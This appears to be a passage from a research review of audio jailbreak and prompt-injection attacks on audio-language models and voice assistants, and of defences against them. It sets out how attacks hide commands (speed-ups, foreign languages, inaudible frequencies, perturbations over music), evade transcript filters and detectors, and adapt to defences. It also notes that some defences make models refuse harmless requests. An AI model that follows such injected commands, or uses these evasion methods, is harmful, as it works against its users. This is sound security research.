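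The experiment also tests part of what AudioJailbreak did not. Its noises contained no spoken command, so a computed sound can still work when played through a loudspeaker without one. But nobody else was speaking and the typed prompt was empty, so the noise had no request to override. Getting a model to write "Hey Qwen" also doesn't show that a device would wake up. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up ignores dedicated wake-word detectors and password checks on payments.

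In a second experiment, they played the noise along with speech to try to spoil the model's transcription of 25 recorded sentences. They used perplexity to measure the model's uncertainty about its output, with 1 meaning complete certainty. Average perplexity was about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise of similar loudness and 14 with the computed noise. Telling the model to ignore background noise only reduced the 14 to 12. The results varied widely between sentences, but spoiling a transcript seems much easier than controlling a response.

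Even a successful recording was fragile. When the researchers changed the sample rate by 20% in either direction, the original file for "Hey Qwen" still worked every time, but the version recorded on the iPhone never did. Full-strength noise reduction cut the original's success rate to 70% and the recording's to 0%. Weaker noise reduction stopped neither. Compressing and restoring the sound with EnCodec, a neural audio compressor, defeated the recording at every quality setting they tried. The researchers point out that an attacker who expected such processing could include it in training. These results apply to sounds trained without it.

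By July 2025, both Gupta and colleagues and Chen and colleagues had tested how losses in playback affect attacks on audio-language models. In a paper that appeared that month, Sadasivan and colleagues write that all earlier attacks had ignored these losses.

### Attacks on live devices

None of these experiments involved a commercial assistant listening in real time. In their 2026 attacks on voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI, Chen, Wang and colleagues sent their sounds through the companies' programming interfaces, not through a loudspeaker.

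In the closest test, *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in AI agent, while volunteers were using it. They report that the attacks worked in realistic surroundings and that people often failed to notice or understand the injected commands. Their attack sound overlaps the user's speech, whereas AudioJailbreak's follows it, and they use a disguised spoken command instead of a computed perturbation. The disguises include speeding up the command, putting it in another language or dialect, distorting it until it resembles noise, and moving it to frequencies people can't hear. The attacker needs no access to the model's parameters.

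Before the physical tests, Liu and colleagues digitally mixed commands with users' speech and tested the recordings on 11 models connected to simulated tools. The average success rate was 49.4%, and the highest was 69.1%, on a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. That model was also among the best at following users' instructions when there was no attack. The model that was weakest at ordinary tasks had the lowest attack success rate, so some of the apparent resistance was probably a failure to understand the command.

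When the attacks were played through the air, success generally fell with distance. Inaudible commands were affected the most, since they depend on a strong signal and on quirks of the microphone. Commands disguised by speed, dialect or language were less affected, and the researchers tested the foreign-language version at 2 to 5 metres. They describe the physical results as evidence from individual cases, specific to the devices and settings they used. A foreign-language command can carry across a room like any other speech. A weak adversary who only wants to hijack an assistant may therefore find a disguised command more practical than a computed suffix, at least against models that follow commands from any voice.

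## Hiding the attack, detecting it and defending against it

In the base version of AudioJailbreak, the victim of a weak adversary hears a voice telling the assistant to ignore the previous instruction. Chen and colleagues therefore tried four ways to disguise the attack, all of which change the carrier audio.

The attacker can disguise the spoken command by speeding it up until it is hard to follow. The attacker accounts for the speed-up when computing the perturbation, so the perturbation works at the final speed. Alternatively, the attacker can replace the command with a harmless spoken question, a sound effect such as birdsong or rain, or music without lyrics, but then the perturbation alone has to produce the response.

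These disguises hide the attacker's intent but leave the sound audible. Straight after speaking, the victim still hears birdsong or a burst of music with the perturbation on top. The weak adversary's method sets no limit on how loud the perturbation can be. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may sound unnatural and suggest that future work could hide it beneath louder parts of the carrier, where people wouldn't hear it. The disguises don't hide the rude reply either, so the victim will know that something has gone wrong, though perhaps not why.

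In AudioHijack, Chen, Wang and colleagues try to hide the perturbation by making it resemble natural echo, as if the original recording came from a more echoing room. Their tampered speech averaged 3.16 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5, while two standard ways of limiting a perturbation scored 2.23 and 1.18. But they got the 3.16 by comparing the tampered speech with a version of the recording that already had echo added, and they ran no listening test.

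### What listeners and filters noticed

Chen and colleagues tested AudioJailbreak's disguises on people. They recruited 30 English speakers through an online survey platform and played them three clips of each kind. The listeners classified each clip as containing no instruction, a harmless instruction, a harmful one or an unclear one. The researchers included silent clips to identify people who weren't paying attention.

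The listeners judged 83% of the undisguised attack sounds harmful, about the same as the 77% for harmful requests without a perturbation. They found 65% of the sped-up sounds unclear, and judged 73% of the sounds based on harmless speech to be harmless instructions. For sound effects and music, they heard no instruction 90% of the time.

This is good evidence that the disguises hide the attacker's intent, but weaker evidence that a victim wouldn't become suspicious. A harsh noise over birdsong also counts as "no instruction", and nobody asked the listeners whether a clip sounded strange. They also weren't talking to an assistant when they heard it. The clips appear to come from the strong adversary's attack, although the weak adversary needs a disguise most. With only three clips of each kind, one unusual clip could change the percentages considerably.

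Chen and colleagues also transcribed the sounds with Whisper and ran the transcripts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Undisguised sounds scored above 0.7 for the strong adversary and above 0.3 for the weak one, while disguised sounds generally scored close to 0. One sped-up version scored 0.35, but speeding it up further lowered the score to 0.02 without reducing its 100% success rate.

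AudioJailbreak uses these scores to indicate how likely victims are to notice the attack. They are better evidence that a filter working from a transcript would miss it, since a noise without words gives the filter nothing to score. *AudioGuard* (2026) makes the related point that testing a safeguard with harmful text prompts read aloud doesn't show whether it can handle threats that a transcript doesn't capture.

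### The extra wait

A long delay might also make the victim suspicious. The total delay from Chen and colleagues' figures can slightly exceed their two-second threshold. These figures are rough, since the model's own delay comes from a general benchmark of language models and the threshold comes from a 1968 paper on how people interact with computers.

Chen and colleagues allow 25 milliseconds for detecting the end of the request, which is a bigger problem. A device that reacts this quickly can't reliably tell a finished request from a pause between words. The researchers note that detectors often wait for about 500 milliseconds of silence to avoid this mistake, but they leave that wait out of the total. Including it brings the total to roughly 1.4 to 2.5 seconds. The victim might still blame a slow connection, as the researchers suggest. An unexpected half-second sound seems more likely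 to attract attention than the delay.

### Warnings in the prompt

Chen and colleagues tested, on Qwen2-Audio, two defences designed for text chatbots. Self-Reminder surrounds the user's request with text that reminds the model to respond responsibly. In-Context Defense shows the model examples of harmful questions followed by refusals. Each group of three figures in the table gives a carrier's ten-try attack success rates, in per cent, with no defence, with Self-Reminder and with In-Context Defense, in that order.

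| Carrier audio | Strong adversary | Weak adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken command or request | 90.0 / 63.7 / 61.4 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| The same, sped up | 88.0 / 65.9 / 68.2 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Harmless speech | 75.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 100 / 26.0 / 10.0 |
| Sound effect | 96.0 / 43.2 / 43.2 | 100 / 53.3 / 30.0 |
| Music | 96.0 / 68.2 / 70.5 | 100 / 42.9 / 22.9 |

The defences had no effect against the weak adversary when the sound contained a spoken command, even a sped-up one. AudioJailbreak attributes this to the command containing only one offensive word, which isn't enough for the model to treat obeying it as irresponsible. In-Context Defense's examples don't help because they teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, not requests to be rude.

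This doesn't fully explain why the defences worked so much better against the other carriers. The extra text may also have disrupted the perturbation, because the attacker had computed each sound for one exact input and the defences changed that input. Where there was a spoken command, the model could still follow it. If so, an attacker who expected such a defence could include its text in the computation, and the low figures would overstate the protection.

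The results for AudioHijack fit this explanation. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave Voxtral-Mini a prompt that described the attack and included examples of normal and hijacked responses. For most of the attacker's goals, the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points. They had trained the attack sounds to work with many different instructions, which is probably why the added text had little effect. The test didn't include a suffix.

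### Checking the response

Llama-Guard-3, a classifier from Meta, labels a request and its response safe or unsafe. It caught 94% to 100% of the strong adversary's successful attacks, depending on the carrier, but also flagged 50% to 100% of the unsuccessful ones. Chen and colleagues count these as false positives and call the classifier overly aggressive.

That standard is harsh, because some of these responses agreed to a harmful request and then only repeated it, and blocking such an exchange does ordinary users no harm. The rates also don't show how often the classifier would flag harmless conversations, and they come from few cases, since unsuccessful attacks made up only 5% to 20% of the examples.

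Llama-Guard-3 caught none of the weak adversary's attacks. AudioJailbreak presents this as a failure of the safeguard, and the researchers reported it to Meta. But there is little reason for a classifier of dangerous content to flag a refusal that contains a swear word. The harm is that the user gets no answer, which is a problem of relevance rather than safety. Attacks that pursued the weak adversary's other possible goals, such as encouraging self-harm or spreading medical misinformation, would have been a fairer test.

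A relevance check is also unreliable. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked the model whether its response matched the user's instruction or reflected an injected command. This caught only 28% of hijacked responses and wrongly flagged 4% of normal ones. It almost never caught forced refusals or false statements that the model couldn't hear the audio, because assistants sometimes give such responses without being attacked. The tone of the weak adversary's rude refusal might make it easier to spot, but a polite version would probably pass.

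### Changing the sound before the model receives it

If the attack depends on a delicate perturbation, a defender can try to damage that perturbation. Chen and colleagues tried compressing the audio with MP3 and AAC, which discard detail people are unlikely to hear, and adding random noise. Both, especially the noise, lowered the strong adversary's success rate, though it stayed above 20% within ten tries. The weak adversary still succeeded in more than 90% of individual attempts.

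One reason AudioJailbreak gives is that some of the spoken commands worked without any perturbation. Cleaning the signal can't remove such a command, because a useful filter has to preserve speech. But this can't fully explain the result, because sounds that contained a spoken command but weren't trained with echo failed completely in the loudspeaker test. Compression and noise probably altered the perturbation less than the room did.

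*ALMGuard* (Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and adds a protective sound. Jin and colleagues assume that audio-language models already contain "safety shortcuts", which are changes to the input that reliably trigger the models' trained caution. They compute a single perturbation that does this for many inputs and add it to frequency bands chosen to suppress jailbreaks while harming speech recognition as little as possible.

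In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether attacks depend on particular frequencies. They used AdvWave-P, an attack that lays its perturbation over the user's spoken request. On Qwen2-Audio, it succeeded on 76.7% of 520 harmful requests. The researchers then removed one frequency band at a time from the perturbation and tested the attack again.

The attack seems to need most of its frequencies rather than any single band. When the researchers divided the frequencies into bands of equal energy, removing any one of them cut the success rate to between 7% and 16%. In an earlier test with eight bands of unequal energy, removing the highest band cut success to 5.4%, but that band contained a large share of the perturbation's energy, and energy alone predicted the ranking of the bands almost perfectly.

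Filtering would help a defender less than this result suggests. The researchers removed frequencies from the perturbation alone, whereas a real filter would also remove part of the user's speech. An attacker can also plan for a filter. In a pilot with 20 requests, the researchers recomputed the perturbation using only about half of the available combinations of time and frequency, chosen at random, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time on average.

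They also tested the bands ALMGuard selects. When weakened in those bands, the attack still succeeded 15% of the time, compared with an average of 17% for random selections of similar size and energy. This doesn't show that ALMGuard's selection locates the attack better than chance, but the experiment didn't test the defence itself, which uses the bands to add a protective sound.

The same study looked at where in the model the attack acts. Removing a band was more likely to stop the attack if it changed the model's internal representation of the audio more. The model processes its input in successive stages called layers, and this relationship was stronger in later layers. It is only a correlation, and experiments that replaced the internal state one layer at a time didn't identify a layer responsible. The method also requires a perturbation that overlaps the request, so the results don't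 apply directly to a suffix.

### Using the model's internal signals

A jailbroken model may recognise that a request is harmful and answer anyway, rather than fail to recognise the harm. *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for this in six open audio-language models. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the middle and later layers, even when the jailbreak succeeded. Yet the internal probability of starting a refusal stayed near zero.

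Their defence connects the two. A small network reads the state of a middle layer and produces a risk score *g* between 0 and 1. If the score is high enough, the defence changes the state *h* of each later layer:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, g\, B_\ell A_\ell h_\ell$$

*A* and *B* are small matrices trained to push the model towards refusal, and *α* sets how strongly they push. The defence increases *α* until the model is sufficiently inclined to refuse.

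AEGIS reduced unsafe responses from an average of 17.9% to 0.4% across the six models and three collections of jailbreaks. When the researchers trained it without examples from the collection used for testing, the average was 2.6%. It worked less well on Voxtral Small, where unsafe responses fell by only roughly half on two of the three unseen collections, to 10.3% and 13.2%.

Liao and colleagues also retrained several other defences on their own data and tested them on Qwen2-Audio. *SARSteer* pushes the model's internal states towards refusal without retraining the model. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) retrains the model to handle plain harmful questions better, and warns that adversarial audio may remain a risk. The simplest alternative transcribes the audio with Whisper first. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses on each collection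 and the percentage-point increase in refusals of harmless requests.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Added refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 0 |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | 12.0 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | 41.6 |
| Reshaped representations | 11.6 | 26.3 | 38.7 | 11.3 |
| Transcription | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| AEGIS, unseen collection | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

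ALMGuard did no better than having no defence. However, the test came from the developers of a competing method, and the collections include many attacks that change the wording or the speakers instead of adding a computed perturbation. ALMGuard may do better against the perturbations it was designed for.

With training on all three collections, AEGIS also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by an average of 6.3 percentage points across the six models, though Liao and colleagues call the increase marginal. The rate roughly doubled on Gemma 4, from 10.8% to 21.2%, and more than tripled on Voxtral Small, from 3.2% to 10.9%. The defence requires access to the model's internal states, and the researchers didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

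Neither AEGIS nor the comparison covers a suffix added by a third party. AEGIS seems unlikely to help against AudioJailbreak's main weak attack, because its risk score is meant to detect harmful requests and the victim's request is harmless. If it did detect the attack, it would push the model towards refusing, which is what the attacker wants.

Chen, Wang and colleagues looked for signs of injection instead. One detector hides part of the audio and measures how much the model's predictions change. When it was tuned so that its miss rate equalled its false-alarm rate, both were 21% to 36%. WaveGuard, an older method that compares predictions before and after distorting the sound, did little better than chance.

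A third detector worked much better. It is a simple classifier that recognises how AudioHijack shifts the model's attention towards the tampered recording. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct, though the second figure depends on how common attacks are. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and tampered recordings, about 2% of clean ones triggered an alarm. At that rate, if only one recording in a thousand were tampered with, about 19 out of 20 alarms would be false.

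An attacker can also adapt. When the researchers made AudioHijack draw less attention to itself, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. The detector might work on a suffix, since a suffix also has to override the user's request, but this is untested.

### The cost to ordinary users

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured how two simpler defences affect attacks and harmless requests, using ten open models, 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The attacks included fictional framing and repeated attempts with different voices, accents or sound effects, but no computed suffix or third-party attacker.

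Without a defence, the models gave harmful responses 24.5% of the time, averaged over plain requests and five attacks. They also refused 17.1% of harmless requests. VoiceShield, a classifier that screens the incoming audio, reduced harmful responses to 16.5% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 30.7%. A defensive prompt reduced harmful responses to 6.4% but raised those refusals to 46.1%.

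VoiceShield's average combines very different results for different attacks. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks spoken in plain terms from 17.6% to 0.4%, but that of repeated attempts with different voices and accents only from 45.8% to 44.1%. The defensive prompt worked against every attack, but made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. That drawback would be especially serious against a weak adversary whose goal is to stop people getting answers.

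### Checking who is speaking

A defence against a third party can instead check whether a sound came from the user. Liu and colleagues developed such a defence, called CADV, for commands that overlap the user's speech. It separates the recording into two tracks and compares their voices. If the voices differ, it transcribes the quieter track and checks for meaningful speech. It blocks the input only if that track is strong enough and contains what could be a command.

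CADV reduced the average success rate of Liu and colleagues' ten attacks from 49.4% to 13.9%. It almost eliminated some of them, including one that used very high frequencies, whose success rate fell from 70.6% to 2.3%. Foreign-language commands still succeeded 29% of the time and sped-up ones 20%. The false alarm rate was 1.5% or less with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting with several people talking. A television on at home could raise it too. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm suspicious commands, but acknowledge that this would be a nuisance.

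Liu and colleagues designed CADV to work without a stored sample of the user's voice because many devices serve several people or strangers, and because attackers can imitate a voice. Sharing is less of a problem for a personal phone or a household with few members. Imitation is also a problem for CADV, which can fail if the attacker plays back or clones the user's voice.

They didn't test CADV on a suffix. A suffix should be easier to separate from the request because the two don't overlap, and this kind of check would be well suited to catching a spoken command in a stranger's voice. But AudioJailbreak's sound effects and music contain no words, so CADV's final step would probably classify them as background noise and let them through. Stored voice samples would not solve this unless the device also removed every sound except the user's voice before passing the audio to the model.
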